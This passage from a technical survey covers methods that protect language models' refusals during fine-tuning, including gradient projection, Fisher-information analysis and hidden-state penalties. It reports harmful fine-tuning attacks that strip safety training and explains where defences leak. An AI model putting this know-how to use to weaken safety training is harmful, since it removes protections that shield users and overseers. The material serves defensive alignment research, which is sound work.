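Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Hu and colleagues adapted the open-weight model Llama-3-8B using a method related to LoRA. Fixing the lengths of the columns in the low-rank factors raised accuracy by 2.1 points, while making the columns perpendicular as well lowered it by 0.09 points.

They also traced some earlier reports of gains to weak baselines. POET, a method that trains orthogonal transformations of a fixed random matrix, had beaten an AdamW baseline stored in 16-bit numbers. With 32-bit storage, its lead shrank from 0.031 to 0.009, and in longer runs it fell behind. They also found no advantage over d = 1 for Yoshihara's assignment of surfaces to layers, in attention or in the other layers. However, they used larger models than Yoshihara and constrained blocks of 32 rows instead of whole matrices.

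### What membership of a surface leaves open

Exact enforcement at every step is practical when the permitted set has a formula that takes little compute, and it can add less than 2% to training time. But the surfaces place few limits on what a network can compute. If W satisfies any of the four rules, so does WO for every orthogonal matrix O, although WO responds to different input features. A rule about norms therefore can't distinguish a matrix that supports honest answers from one that supports deceptive answers.

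The best-performing version in the table excludes no useful matrix, because each row's direction and learned length can together represent any nonzero row. Hu and colleagues also trained ordinary weights with Muon and normalised the rows only when the network computed its output. This version could represent the same functions but achieved less than half the improvement. The gain must therefore come largely from how training changes the weights, which is further evidence that the path of training affects the result, at least for the training loss reached in a fixed number of steps.

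In networks with normalisation layers, the sphere's radius matters little. An and colleagues varied it fivefold in their 600-million-weight model, and perplexity on the spectral sphere stayed between 15.28 and 15.31. A sphere also does not limit the weights' total movement. On the Frobenius sphere, each update rotates the weights by an angle, in radians, roughly equal to the step size. At a step size of 0.01, about 314 updates in a consistent direction could turn a matrix into its negative.

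None of the four studies measured honesty or harmful behaviour, and nobody can specify which weights a constraint on either should permit. Clipping each weight to an interval, which projects the weights onto a box, would take as little compute as rescaling them, but someone would first have to prove that every network in the box behaves acceptably.

### Bounds on sensitivity to inputs

Limiting the spectral norms of a network's layers can help guarantee a bound on how much the output changes when the input changes. A network has Lipschitz constant L if two inputs at distance ε always produce outputs at most Lε apart. In a plain chain of layers whose activation functions do not magnify differences, L is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms, so with three layers of norm 2, L is at most 8. If such a three-layer network outputs a danger score for each request, and a request scores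 0.4 above the threshold for refusal, changing the input by a distance of less than 0.05 cannot bring the score below the threshold.

Useful bounds of this kind are hard to obtain for large language models. Each block usually adds its output to its input, so a block whose own computation has constant 1 can still double the difference between two inputs. Multiplying these factors of two across 28 blocks gives a bound of about 268 million, which guarantees almost nothing. Attention multiplies inputs by one another, so its sensitivity also depends on how large the inputs are. Normalisation layers can magnify differences between very small inputs. The spectral-sphere method limits how much each constrained matrix can stretch its input, which is a much weaker guarantee than a useful bound on the whole network.

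Even a small L would not show that any answer is right, because a network that gives the same false answer to every question has L = 0. Distance between inputs is also a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. Adding the word "not" to a question may be a small change that should reverse the answer. The answer should often stay the same when a question is completely reworded.

The two-weight model has the same problem. Every weight vector on the circle has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and both (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit the training example perfectly. On the input (1, −1), the first outputs 1 and the second outputs −1.

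## Removing forbidden directions from each update

A step constraint can target one behaviour, whereas a rule about the size of a weight matrix applies equally to every behaviour the matrix supports. The developer estimates which weight directions most affect the target behaviour, then removes those directions from every update. Researchers usually propose this to stop fine-tuning on new data from making a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

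### The projection formula

The formula g − (v·g)v, which deletes one direction v from a gradient g, extends to several directions. One collects them as the columns of a matrix U. The columns must be orthonormal, which means that each has length 1 and all are perpendicular to one another. The constrained gradient is then:

g′ = g − U(Uᵀg)

The vector Uᵀg lists how much of the gradient g lies along each forbidden direction. Multiplying it by U gives the part of g to subtract.

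Suppose a model has three weights, and two losses that must not change have the gradients a = (1, 1, 0) and b = (0, 1, 1), which are not perpendicular. Scaling a to length 1 gives the first column, (1, 1, 0)/√2. Subtracting b's component along that column from b leaves (−0.5, 0.5, 1), and scaling this to length 1 gives the second column, (−1, 1, 2)/√6. If the training data produce the gradient g = (2, 1, 2), its components along the two columns are (1.5, 1.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5, 1). Subtracting both from g leaves g′ = (1, −1, 1), which is perpendicular to a and b. Subtracting g's components along a and b instead would have removed too much and left (0.5, −2, 0.5), which is not perpendicular to a because their inner product is −1.5.

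A small change in the weights alters a loss by roughly the inner product of that change with the loss's gradient. If the inner product is zero, the protected loss stays the same to a first approximation, which ignores curvature. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also proves that, of all directions perpendicular to the protected gradients, −g′ lowers the training loss fastest.

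### Origins in continual learning

The technique comes from continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another. These networks tend to lose earlier skills as they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Orthogonal Gradient Descent (2019) stores gradients of the network's outputs on examples from earlier tasks and makes each new update perpendicular to them. Gradient Projection Memory (2021) stores the main directions of the inputs each layer received during earlier tasks and removes those directions from new updates. If every row of the update to a weight matrix is perpendicular to an old input, the matrix's output for that input doesn't change.

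Both methods protect a list of known tasks. In a language model, the behaviour to protect is broader, and successive training stages may use different objectives as well as different data. Three methods published between January and April 2026 adapt the projection to this setting.

### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

Companies such as OpenAI let customers fine-tune their models on uploaded data. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite earlier work in which ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, undid the safety training of GPT-3.5. Their method, Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning, does the following at every step:

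1. It computes the task gradient from a batch of 64 examples in the customer's data.
2. It computes a safety gradient from a single example, in which a user asks how to bypass safety checks and the assistant refuses.
3. If the inner product of the two gradients is zero or positive, it uses the task gradient unchanged, because a small step would not make the refusal less likely.
4. If the inner product is negative, it arranges the safety gradient for each block of weights as a matrix and finds the k leading left singular vectors, the strongest directions among the matrix's columns. It removes these from the task gradient.

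The method therefore recomputes its subspace at every conflicting step. A rank k of 10 to 20 worked best, and ranks of 100 or more lowered accuracy in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues justify using a single example by comparing its subspace with the subspace from a batch of safety examples. The overlap was above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ten directions accounted for 85% of the safety gradient's squared singular values, compared with 45% for mathematics and 35% for code. This is weaker evidence for a compact safety subspace than it seems, because a weight matrix's gradient is a sum of one rank-1 term per token, so a short refusal can only produce a low-rank gradient. Other researchers dispute that a separate safety subspace exists.

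The tests used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The attack success rate is the share of malicious requests that a model answers instead of refusing. After five passes through 100 harmful examples, plain fine-tuning raised this rate from 1.5% to 95.5% in Llama, from 23.6% to 98.5% in Mistral and from 12.1% to 98.8% in Qwen. With the projection, the rates were 1.9%, 24.0% and 12.4%, close to each model's starting rate.

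Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals. Training Llama on database code raised its attack success rate to 28.5%. The projection reduced this to 0, while the score on the coding task fell from 98.3% to 98.0%. Mistral fine-tuned on mathematics with the projection had an attack success rate of 1.8%, compared with 23.6% before fine-tuning. Deleting directions can't explain why the model became safer than it was at the start. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to updates that happened to agree with the safety gradient, since the method leaves those updates unchanged. They didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, so a model that had become too cautious could still score well.

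The paper proves that the projection slows learning of the task by a factor of at most r/(r − k), where r is the number of rows in a block and k is the number of directions removed from it. For r = 4,096 and k = 10, the bound is 1.0024. But the proof assumes that the safety subspace is random and unrelated to the task gradient, while the method is based on the observation that the two often conflict.

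### Protecting general ability during safety training

Safety training can itself damage a model, for example by making it worse at following instructions. Sun and colleagues therefore reverse the roles in Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), which trains the model on refusals and removes forbidden directions from each update to protect its general ability.

The subspace comes from 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. OGPSA averages the gradients within each set and makes the two averages perpendicular, which gives a subspace of rank 2. It recomputes this subspace every 30 steps in ordinary fine-tuning and every 5 steps in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Between refreshes, OGPSA removes the same two directions from every safety gradient, whether or not that gradient conflicts with them.

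Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples. The table gives scores in per cent for Qwen after ordinary fine-tuning; higher is better in every row.

| Test | Original model | Plain safety training | With OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks (StrongReject) | 44.8 | 90.5 | 87.4 |
| Refusal of toxic requests (WildChat) | 16.0 | 64.2 | 57.6 |
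| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 57.3 | 63.0 |

Here the projection recovered most of the lost ability but gave up some of the safety gain. With DPO, it improved both on these tests, raising resistance to jailbreaks from 63.6% to 72.6% and accuracy on factual questions from 1.6% to 3.4%.

The headline result is less informative. With fine-tuning and DPO run in sequence, OGPSA raised Qwen's average gain from 33.98% to 42.74% and Llama's from 19.74% to 32.98%. The average gain is the mean percentage change from the original model over ten tests, so a test with a very low starting score has a large influence on it. On SimpleQA, Qwen scored 0.53% without the projection and 3.03% with it, and this 2.5-point difference accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points by which the average gain rose. For Llama, SimpleQA accounts for 15.8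 points, more than the whole rise of 13.2, so without this test plain training would have had the higher average gain. Sun and colleagues advise reading the average together with the individual scores.

Preserving factual accuracy required refreshing the subspace during training. A subspace computed once at the start left SimpleQA at 1.50% after DPO, no better than the 1.57% without any projection, because the important directions change as the weights move. Accuracy also depended on the reference data. In ordinary fine-tuning, SimpleQA was 1.16% with a subspace built from the helpful examples alone and 3.70% with one built from the truthful examples alone. Sun and colleagues conclude that the reference examples should match the abilities one wants to keep, although using 200 mathematics problems also protected factual recall, with a score of 3.44%. They also ran the older Gradient Projection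 Memory on the same task, and it preserved instruction following nearly as well but left SimpleQA at 1.06%.

### Constraining weights and activations together

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that limits on weight updates are not enough. A layer's output depends on its weights W and the activations h it receives from earlier layers. To a first approximation, Wh changes by ΔW·h + W·Δh. Freezing the layer's weights removes only the first term, and changes in earlier layers can still produce the second.

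Peng and colleagues' weight constraint resembles Gradient Projection Memory. Before fine-tuning, the developers run harmful prompts that the model refuses and record the inputs to the last matrix in each feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. They collect these inputs as the columns of a matrix X and compute the eigenvectors of XXᵀ. The method forbids the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, which are the directions in which the recorded inputs are strong, and allows those whose eigenvalues fall below a threshold. The rank therefore depends on the threshold and can differ between layers, and Peng and colleagues don't report it. They compute the subspace only once.

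If Π is the projection onto the allowed directions, the method replaces an update ΔW with ΔWΠ. Suppose the only recorded input is (1, 1) and one row of the update is (2, 0), which would change the output for that input by 2. Projection replaces the row with (1, −1), which leaves that output unchanged.

The activation constraint is soft because it only adds a penalty, which grows as 100 features linked to refusals drift from their original values on harmful prompts. A sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a small number of active features, identifies these 100 features.

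Peng and colleagues fine-tuned four models on three harmless tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news stories and solving school mathematics problems. The harmful score is the percentage of responses to malicious prompts that a classifier flags as unsafe. The table shows averages across the three tasks.

| Model | Harmful score, plain | Harmful score, constrained | Task accuracy, plain | Task accuracy, constrained |
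|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5 | 10.8 | 85.0 | 85.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0 | 9.8 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5 | 24.2 | 85.8 | 85.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2 | 10.1 | 90.7 | 91.6 |

A separate comparison tested whether both constraints are needed. For Llama-3 and Gemma, the weight constraint alone gave harmful scores of about 17, against 10.9 and 10.1 for both together. For Mistral, the weight constraint did better alone, with 19.3 against 23.8, which contradicts the claim that neither constraint is enough on its own. The protection also weakened at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, five times the default, where the harmful score reached 68, compared with 80 for plain fine-tuning.

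### Compute and memory

Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning took 1.61 GPU-hours on a mixture of mathematics and harmful data, 28% more than plain fine-tuning. It must also hold a second gradient in memory, which takes 16 GB for 8 billion weights at two bytes each.

OGPSA lengthened a training run by 61%, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. The usual alternative, mixing 10,000 general examples into the training data, took 4 hours 5 minutes. OGPSA also stores two forbidden directions, each with one number per weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, they together take up about 28 GB at two bytes per number.

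Most of the computing time added by Peng and colleagues' method comes before fine-tuning. For Llama-2-7B, the sparse autoencoder took 6.5 hours to train on one GPU, and the projection matrices took 18 minutes to compute. A developer can reuse both in later fine-tuning runs of the same model. During fine-tuning, each pass through the data took 44 to 46 minutes instead of 42, and memory use rose from 44.2 to 46 GB.

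All the scores and resource-use figures for the three methods come from the teams that proposed them. None of the models had more than 9 billion weights, and Sun and colleagues report no error bars.

### When the optimiser undoes the projection

Projecting the gradient guarantees a permitted update only if the optimiser multiplies the whole gradient by one step size, as plain gradient descent does. Adam gives each weight its own scaling factor, which is small for weights whose recent gradients have been large. Suppose the forbidden direction is (1, −1) and the projected gradient is (1, 1), so their inner product is 0. If Adam scales the two entries by 1 and 0.1, the update becomes (1, 0.1), and its inner product with the forbidden direction is 0.9.

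*UP-MOPD* (2026) proves that Adam's scaling can violate a related rule, which forbids updates that raise the loss in any of several domains. Because Adam scales each parameter's update separately, it can turn a step that lowers every loss into one that raises at least one of them. The proof does not show that every Adam step does this.

The size of the leak depends on how unequal the factors are. *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) bounds the leak above by the product of the two vectors' lengths and the largest deviation of any factor from the average. In the example, both vectors have length √2 and the factors deviate by 0.45 from their average of 0.55, so the bound is 0.9, which equals the actual leak. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) measures the leak relative to the step, as the share of the rescaled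 step's length that lies in the protected subspace. For the update (1, 0.1), this share is about 0.63. It may be much smaller in a network with billions of weights and only a few forbidden directions, unless the scaling factors line up with those directions.

Momentum can also move the model in a forbidden direction. Adam averages recent gradients, so if the forbidden directions change, the average still contains gradients that satisfied only the old constraint. Weight decay can do the same, even if the gradient is zero, because it shrinks every weight by a small fraction of its value. For the weights (3, 1), this shrinkage has a component along (1, −1).

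The remedy is to let the optimiser compute its complete change Δ, including momentum and weight decay, and to project that:

Δ′ = Δ − U(UᵀΔ)

In the example, (1, 0.1) becomes (0.55, 0.55), which is again perpendicular to (1, −1). *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) compares projection before and after Adam. Rounding can reintroduce a forbidden component, so the version that projects after Adam also checks the change stored in the weights and corrects it up to three times.

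None of the three safety methods includes this remedy in its published algorithm. Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning projects the gradient, and its proofs assume plain gradient descent, but its experiments used AdamW. Its momentum setting gives the previous step's gradient half the weight of the current one, so an update left unprojected still affects the next step. Peng and colleagues describe projecting the weight update, but their algorithm projects the gradient, and they also trained with AdamW. Sun and colleagues set weight decay to zero, which removes one source of movement along the forbidden directions. Their algorithm takes a plain gradient step, but their training details don't name the optimiser.

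The measured scores are still evidence for the procedures as the teams ran them, but Zhang and colleagues' bound on the loss of safety doesn't apply to their own AdamW runs. Projecting the final change instead of the gradient would need the same matrix products, so the correction should add little computation.

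## Why blocking a direction often fails to block a behaviour

Even a projection that the optimiser can't undo may fail to protect a behaviour. It works well only if the network can learn the new task without the forbidden directions, if those directions stay the same as the weights move, and if training can't reach the unwanted result by changing something else. Work from 2025 and 2026 casts doubt on each of these assumptions, with stronger evidence against some than others.

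### Whether safety has directions of its own

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025) tested whether any set of weight directions controls safe behaviour and little else. They used two Llama models and three Qwen-2.5 models, with 1 to 7 billion weights. Each model has a base version and an aligned version, which was trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The researchers subtracted the base weights from the aligned weights to get the alignment update. They took its leading singular vectors, the directions in which alignment training changed each matrix most, as candidates for a safety subspace. Because alignment training also teaches general helpfulness, the researchers made a second set of candidates by fine-tuning base models on safe answers alone.

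They then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 mathematics problems, on 4,000 harmful answers, or on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. After training, they projected the total weight change once, either keeping only the part inside the candidate subspace (parallel projection) or deleting that part (orthogonal projection). As controls, they used the same number of directions, either chosen at random from the alignment update's singular vectors or taken from a random matrix. They measured usefulness by accuracy on school mathematics, and harmfulness by having another language model score responses to malicious requests from 1 to 5.

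Harmful fine-tuning did not move the weights along the leading directions more than fine-tuning on mathematics did, as it should have if those directions were specific to safety. The share of each update's squared length that lay in the subspace simply grew with the number of directions, for both kinds of data and for the random controls. But movement along the leading directions often changed behaviour more. The table shows the effect of keeping a quarter of the directions. The random quarter comes from the alignment update's own singular vectors.

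| Model | Accuracy (%), before → after fine-tuning | Random quarter | Leading quarter | Harm score, before → after fine-tuning | Random quarter | Leading quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13 → 36 | 16 | 21 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.11 | 3.29 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 47 → 61 | 50 | 53 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.66 | 1.80 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 61 → 72 | 63 | 64 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.55 | 1.71 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74 → 81 | 75 | 74 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.44 | 1.56 |
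| Llama-2-7B | 20 → 30 | 23 | 24 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 1.91 | 2.34 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training in these directions has a large effect, whether useful or harmful. The results for the two smallest models fit this well. In the three larger models, the leading quarter raised the harm score noticeably more than the random quarter did, but improved accuracy by one point at most. Those results don't rule out some special connection with safety.

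Orthogonal projection of the mixed update comes closest to a real defence. Deleting more of the leading directions lowered both accuracy and harmfulness. But deleting random directions lowered harmfulness at a similar rate and accuracy more slowly, so targeting the supposed safety directions had no advantage. The printed tables for this test are labelled as parallel projection and show both scores rising, so they don't confirm the size of the effect.

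The study also measured how much the leading directions of different updates overlap. For two single directions, the overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between them, so (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have an overlap of 0.36. Two random 1,000-dimensional subspaces of a 4,000-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 0.25. Alignment training installs refusals and harmful fine-tuning removes them, so their updates should overlap heavily if there is a safety subspace. This pair did not have the highest overlap in any layer of any model. Mathematics and harmful fine-tuning typically overlapped more. In the models fine-tuned on safe answers alone, the highest overlap was between mathematics and safety.

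The results were similar for activations, single layers, and a model that had learned safety through direct preference optimisation. Other researchers have found a direction in a model's activations that switches refusals on or off. Ponkshe and colleagues accept this, but point out that controlling refusals in one fixed model doesn't show that the direction serves only safety or survives fine-tuning. Their study covers only linear subspaces, so safety could still occupy a separate region with a more complicated shape.

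### Why a refusal can still have a compact gradient

Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning found that ten directions accounted for most of the safety gradient in a Llama model. The result seems to contradict this study, but the two papers measured different things. Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning measured the gradient of one refusal, which shows what small changes to the current weights would affect that refusal, whereas this study measured an alignment update, the sum of everything a long stage of training changed.

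The directions in a compact safety gradient can also affect other abilities. Suppose a model's refusal score is x and its mathematics score is x + y. The refusal gradient is the single direction (1, 0), but the mathematics score also depends on x. Forbidding changes to x reduces the mathematics gradient from (1, 1) to (0, 1), which halves how much a small gradient step improves mathematics.

In a large network, how much the method reduces task performance depends on how many directions it deletes and how much the task needs them. Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning needs only 10 to 20 directions per block. The smallest subspace that Ponkshe and colleagues tried had 1% of each matrix's full rank, or about 40 directions for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, and they never recomputed it. Their results are therefore evidence against filters built from an alignment update, but less direct evidence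 against a subspace that is recomputed as the weights change during training.

### Fisher information and the fourth-power law

Fisher information measures how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. If a model has a single weight z and gives a certain answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the Fisher information for z is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at z = 0. For a small change in z, the KL divergence between the old and new models is about half the Fisher information times the change squared. Moving z from 0 to 0.2 should produce a divergence of ½ × 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.005 nats, which matches the exact value to three decimal places.

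With many weights, Fisher information is a matrix F, and a small weight change Δ produces a KL divergence of about ½ΔᵀFΔ. The eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which a small change affects the outputs most. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) compute F on prompts for one skill, such as refusing harmful requests, and define the sensitive subspace as the span of its leading eigenvectors. Their alignment loss is the fall in the average log-probability of ideal answers. This equals the KL divergence because they assume that the model starts out giving exactly those answers.

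A random update would be almost harmless under this definition. In a model with a billion weights, a random direction has on average only a hundred-millionth of its squared length in a given ten-dimensional subspace. Yet fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals. Springer and colleagues explain this with the Alignment Instability Condition, which has three parts:

1. A few directions, each with a sensitivity of at least λ, account for nearly all the Fisher information.
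2. The first fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in those directions.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them, with a strength of at least γ.

The derivation uses gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, where the time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Over a short time, the weights move by approximately

−t·g + ½t²·Hg

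where g is the initial gradient and the matrix H, the Hessian, gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. Almost none of the first term lies in the sensitive subspace, by the second condition. Part of Hg does, by the third. The drift into the sensitive subspace therefore grows as t², and since the alignment loss grows as the square of the drift, it grows as t⁴.

An example with two weights shows how training can move a sensitive weight even when the initial gradient does not. Let L = −x + 0.1xy, start at x = y = 0, and let y be the sensitive direction, with a Fisher information of 100. The gradient is (−1 + 0.1y, 0.1x), which equals (−1, 0) at the start, so training at first changes only x. As x grows, the second entry becomes positive and training decreases y. To leading order, x = t and y = −0.05t², where t is training time. The alignment loss is then ½ × 100 × y²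 = 0.125t⁴, which is 0.125 at t = 1 and 2.0 at t = 2. The exact path gives 2.01 at t = 2.

Doubling the training time t multiplies the damage by 16, and Springer and colleagues suggest this explains why refusals collapse after seeming stable. Data that push directly on the sensitive directions do more damage at the very start, because in that case the drift grows as t and the loss as t².

### How far the theorem reaches

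The theorem describes training without a projection, so it doesn't prove that projection fails. Its second condition requires only that the first gradient avoid the sensitive directions, whereas a projection removes the sensitive component at every step. In the example, deleting the y component of each update keeps y at zero however large x becomes, and the alignment loss stays at zero.

The case against projection depends on the sensitive directions changing during training. Suppose refusals depend on s = y + 0.05x² and the alignment loss is 50s². At the starting point, the sensitive direction is exactly y. If the projection removes the y component from each update, x reaches 2 at t = 2, s is 0.2 and the alignment loss is 2.0, the same damage as before, because the sensitive direction is no longer y. If the method instead recomputes the sensitive direction at every step, with a step size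 of 0.1, the alignment loss at t = 2 is only about 0.005, because the only remaining error comes from the curvature within each step.

Training without any projection would have done even less harm here, because y falls by about 0.05t² and almost cancels the growth of 0.05x², leaving a loss of roughly 0.0002 at t = 2. So an outdated projection can cause damage that unconstrained training would have avoided. This example satisfies all three parts of the Alignment Instability Condition, yet its loss does not grow as t⁴ under gradient flow. In an appendix, Springer and colleagues add a requirement that the coupling outweigh the rotation of the subspace, which the example violates. In their main text, they say rotation contributes only constant factors and lower-order corrections.

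A related weakness is that the proof subtracts an error term of order t³ from a bound of order t⁴. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴ (0.001 against 0.0001 at t = 0.1), so the resulting bound can be negative and guarantee nothing. The example with a fixed sensitive direction avoids this problem because its alignment loss is exactly quadratic.

The experiments tested other parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues estimated Fisher information from 100 safe responses and found that a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. With one gradient per response, the estimate can't have more than 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so part of the low-rank structure comes from the sample size. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from the weight changes. Harmfulness was again scored from 1 to 5.

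After full fine-tuning, the overlap score separated most of the risky datasets from the harmless ones. The exception was a set of 100 ordinary-looking instructions that earlier researchers had selected for their tendency to weaken safety. This set raised Llama's harm score from 1.11 to 3.70, but its overlap score was similar to those of the harmless sets. With LoRA, the overlap score did not clearly track harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions, which makes a Fisher matrix from before fine-tuning unreliable. They describe the score as a forecast, but it uses the finished weight changes, so a developer can calculate it only after training.

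Some runs did not damage safety. Llama's harm score was 1.11 at the start and 1.10 after LoRA training on dialogue summaries or mathematics. The experiments don't measure how harm changes with training time, so they don't test the fourth-power law. They also include no run with projection.

### Other routes to the same behaviour

A projection that follows the sensitive directions perfectly can still fail if training produces the unwanted behaviour by other means. In the two-weight model with one training example, freezing y left x free to fit the data. A language model has billions of weights and many layers, and later layers can make up for changes that a constraint blocks in earlier ones.

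*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), by Wei, Huang and colleagues, provided early evidence by studying the weights that refusals depend on. Springer and colleagues report that removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed safe behaviour, while removing a random 3% had a negligible effect. Yet freezing the critical regions during fine-tuning failed to preserve safety, according to Ponkshe and colleagues, who cite a second study with the same outcome. Even if safe behaviour depends on certain weights, changes to other weights can still disrupt it. However, Ponkshe and colleagues also mention a method that froze whole layers and did prevent the loss of safety.

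Song, Ahn and Yun reported a related result for ordinary training in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (2024). Most of a network's gradient often lies in a few directions of high curvature. When they removed those directions from every update, the networks learned about as well as before. When they kept only those directions, the loss stopped falling. The part of the gradient that looks most important may therefore contribute little to learning. Their networks were small, and they did not study safety.

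Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Anchor* that limits on weight distance, update directions or internal representations each confine only part of a very large space, so prolonged fine-tuning can restore harmful behaviour by another route while satisfying the limit. In their main comparison, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary tasks with 10% harmful examples mixed in. When they used no defence, a classifier flagged 70.7% of the model's answers to harmful requests as harmful, averaged over four tasks. Three defences that act on weights, gradients or internal representations reduced this only to between 52% and 63%. The comparison did not include Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning or any other method that recomputes a forbidden subspace during training.

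An alternative is to block harmful examples instead of directions. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed component after the last layer of an open-weight model. The component leaves the model's outputs almost unchanged, but during fine-tuning it blocks the gradient of any example whose internal representation lies in a region that the developer has calibrated on known harmful examples. In all six combinations of model and dataset, harmful fine-tuning left the attack success rate unchanged. However, the defenders already had the harmful examples used in these tests. On the hardest dataset, the component also blocked 21% of the safe examples for one model and 31% for the other.

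Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on continuing to block harmful examples. If some fall outside the calibrated region, their updates gradually distort the arrangement of representations that the blocking relies on. Covering more examples helps only up to a point, because the method uses directions absent from all the recorded harmful representations, and these run out as the collection grows. An exact version is feasible for only tens of examples. An approximate version can handle more, but harmful and safe examples eventually become too similar to separate with one threshold. The approach also assumes that users can't easily remove the component.

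### Recomputed subspaces, curvature and outputs

Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning handles the rotation of the forbidden subspace by recomputing it. Its results on harmful data are the best evidence that projection can work for a while despite the general arguments against it. Recomputing the subspace doesn't help if safety and the task need the same directions, and it can't rule out other routes to the behaviour that the safety examples don't reveal.

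Springer and colleagues recommend methods that also limit the curvature term Hg, but they did not test one, and they think the necessary calculations currently take too much computation. Calculating Hg itself requires only a second gradient at a nearby point. In the example with L = −x + 0.1xy, the gradient is (−1, 0) at the origin and (−1, −0.01) at (−0.1, 0), which is 0.1 times the gradient away. Dividing the difference by 0.1 gives Hg = (0, −0.1), so the coming push on y can be detected before y moves. It is harder to estimate the sensitive directions of a network with billions of weights and keep that estimate current.

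Constraining a network's outputs doesn't require identifying the weights that produce them. Lu and colleagues constrain a language model's final hidden state, a vector whose inner product with each token's vector gives the score of that token as the next one. When the token vectors are frozen, a change elsewhere in the network can affect the answer only through the hidden state, so they call it a bottleneck.

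Before fine-tuning, the defence records the vector h for eight harmful requests that the aligned model refuses. During training, it adds a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the current and recorded vectors. This reduced the average share of harmful answers from 70.7% to 5.7%. Average performance on the four ordinary tasks was 78.2%, compared with 78.1% without the defence. With DeepAlign, an earlier method that keeps the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens close to those of the safe model, 25.1% of answers were harmful and average performance was 76.0%.

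The penalty's effect depended on which layer it was applied to. On one task, a penalty on the second of 32 layers left 76.8% of answers harmful, compared with 55.9% on the thirtieth layer and 5.8% on the last. Later layers may compensate for constraints on earlier ones, which would explain this pattern.

Although the bottleneck covers every route through the network, the penalty applies only to the recorded requests, at the point where the answer begins. Protection for other requests depends on the model representing them similarly. In the aligned model, the average distance from one recorded request was 2.5 for unseen harmful requests and 6.8 for harmless ones, which helps explain why even a single recorded request worked well. The penalty is also a soft constraint, and its strength affects the result. Lu and colleagues tested several strengths for their own method but ran Lisa, Vaccine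 and Booster, the three defences on weights, gradients and representations, at their published settings, so the comparison may favour their method. The method preserves the model's existing refusals but doesn't address prompts that get past them without fine-tuning.

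## Penalties, trust regions and limits on total drift

A penalty such as Lu and colleagues' sets no maximum drift in advance, whereas a constraint does. Let f(w) be the training loss at the weights w, g(w) a measure of drift such as KL divergence, and ε the most drift the developer will accept. The constrained problem is:

minimise f(w) subject to g(w) ≤ ε

The penalised problem, with a fixed coefficient c, is:

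minimise f(w) + c·g(w)

The limit ε has the same units as the drift, so anyone can check whether the finished model satisfies it. The coefficient c only sets how strongly training penalises drift.

### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method adjusts the price during training. It replaces c with a multiplier λ, which usually starts at zero. The weights take ordinary gradient steps on f(w) + λ·(g(w) − ε), and λ changes as well:

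new λ = old λ + step size × (g(w) − ε), or zero if that is negative

The multiplier rises while drift exceeds the limit and falls when drift is below it.

In the two-weight model with one training example, suppose the weights should end at most 0.5 from their starting point, so that g = ½(x² + y²) has a limit of ε = 0.125. For any λ, the best weights are x = y = 1/(2 + λ). For simplicity, let the weights reach that point before each change in λ, and let the step size for λ be 8. At λ = 0 the weights are (0.5, 0.5) and g is 0.25. This exceeds the limit by 0.125, so λ rises to 1. The weights then fall back to (0.33, 0.33), where g is only 0.111, and λ drops to 0.889. λ then continues through 0.847 and 0.834 towards 0.828, the value a developer would have had to guess with a fixed penalty. At that value, both weights are about 0.354 and the distance is exactly 0.5.

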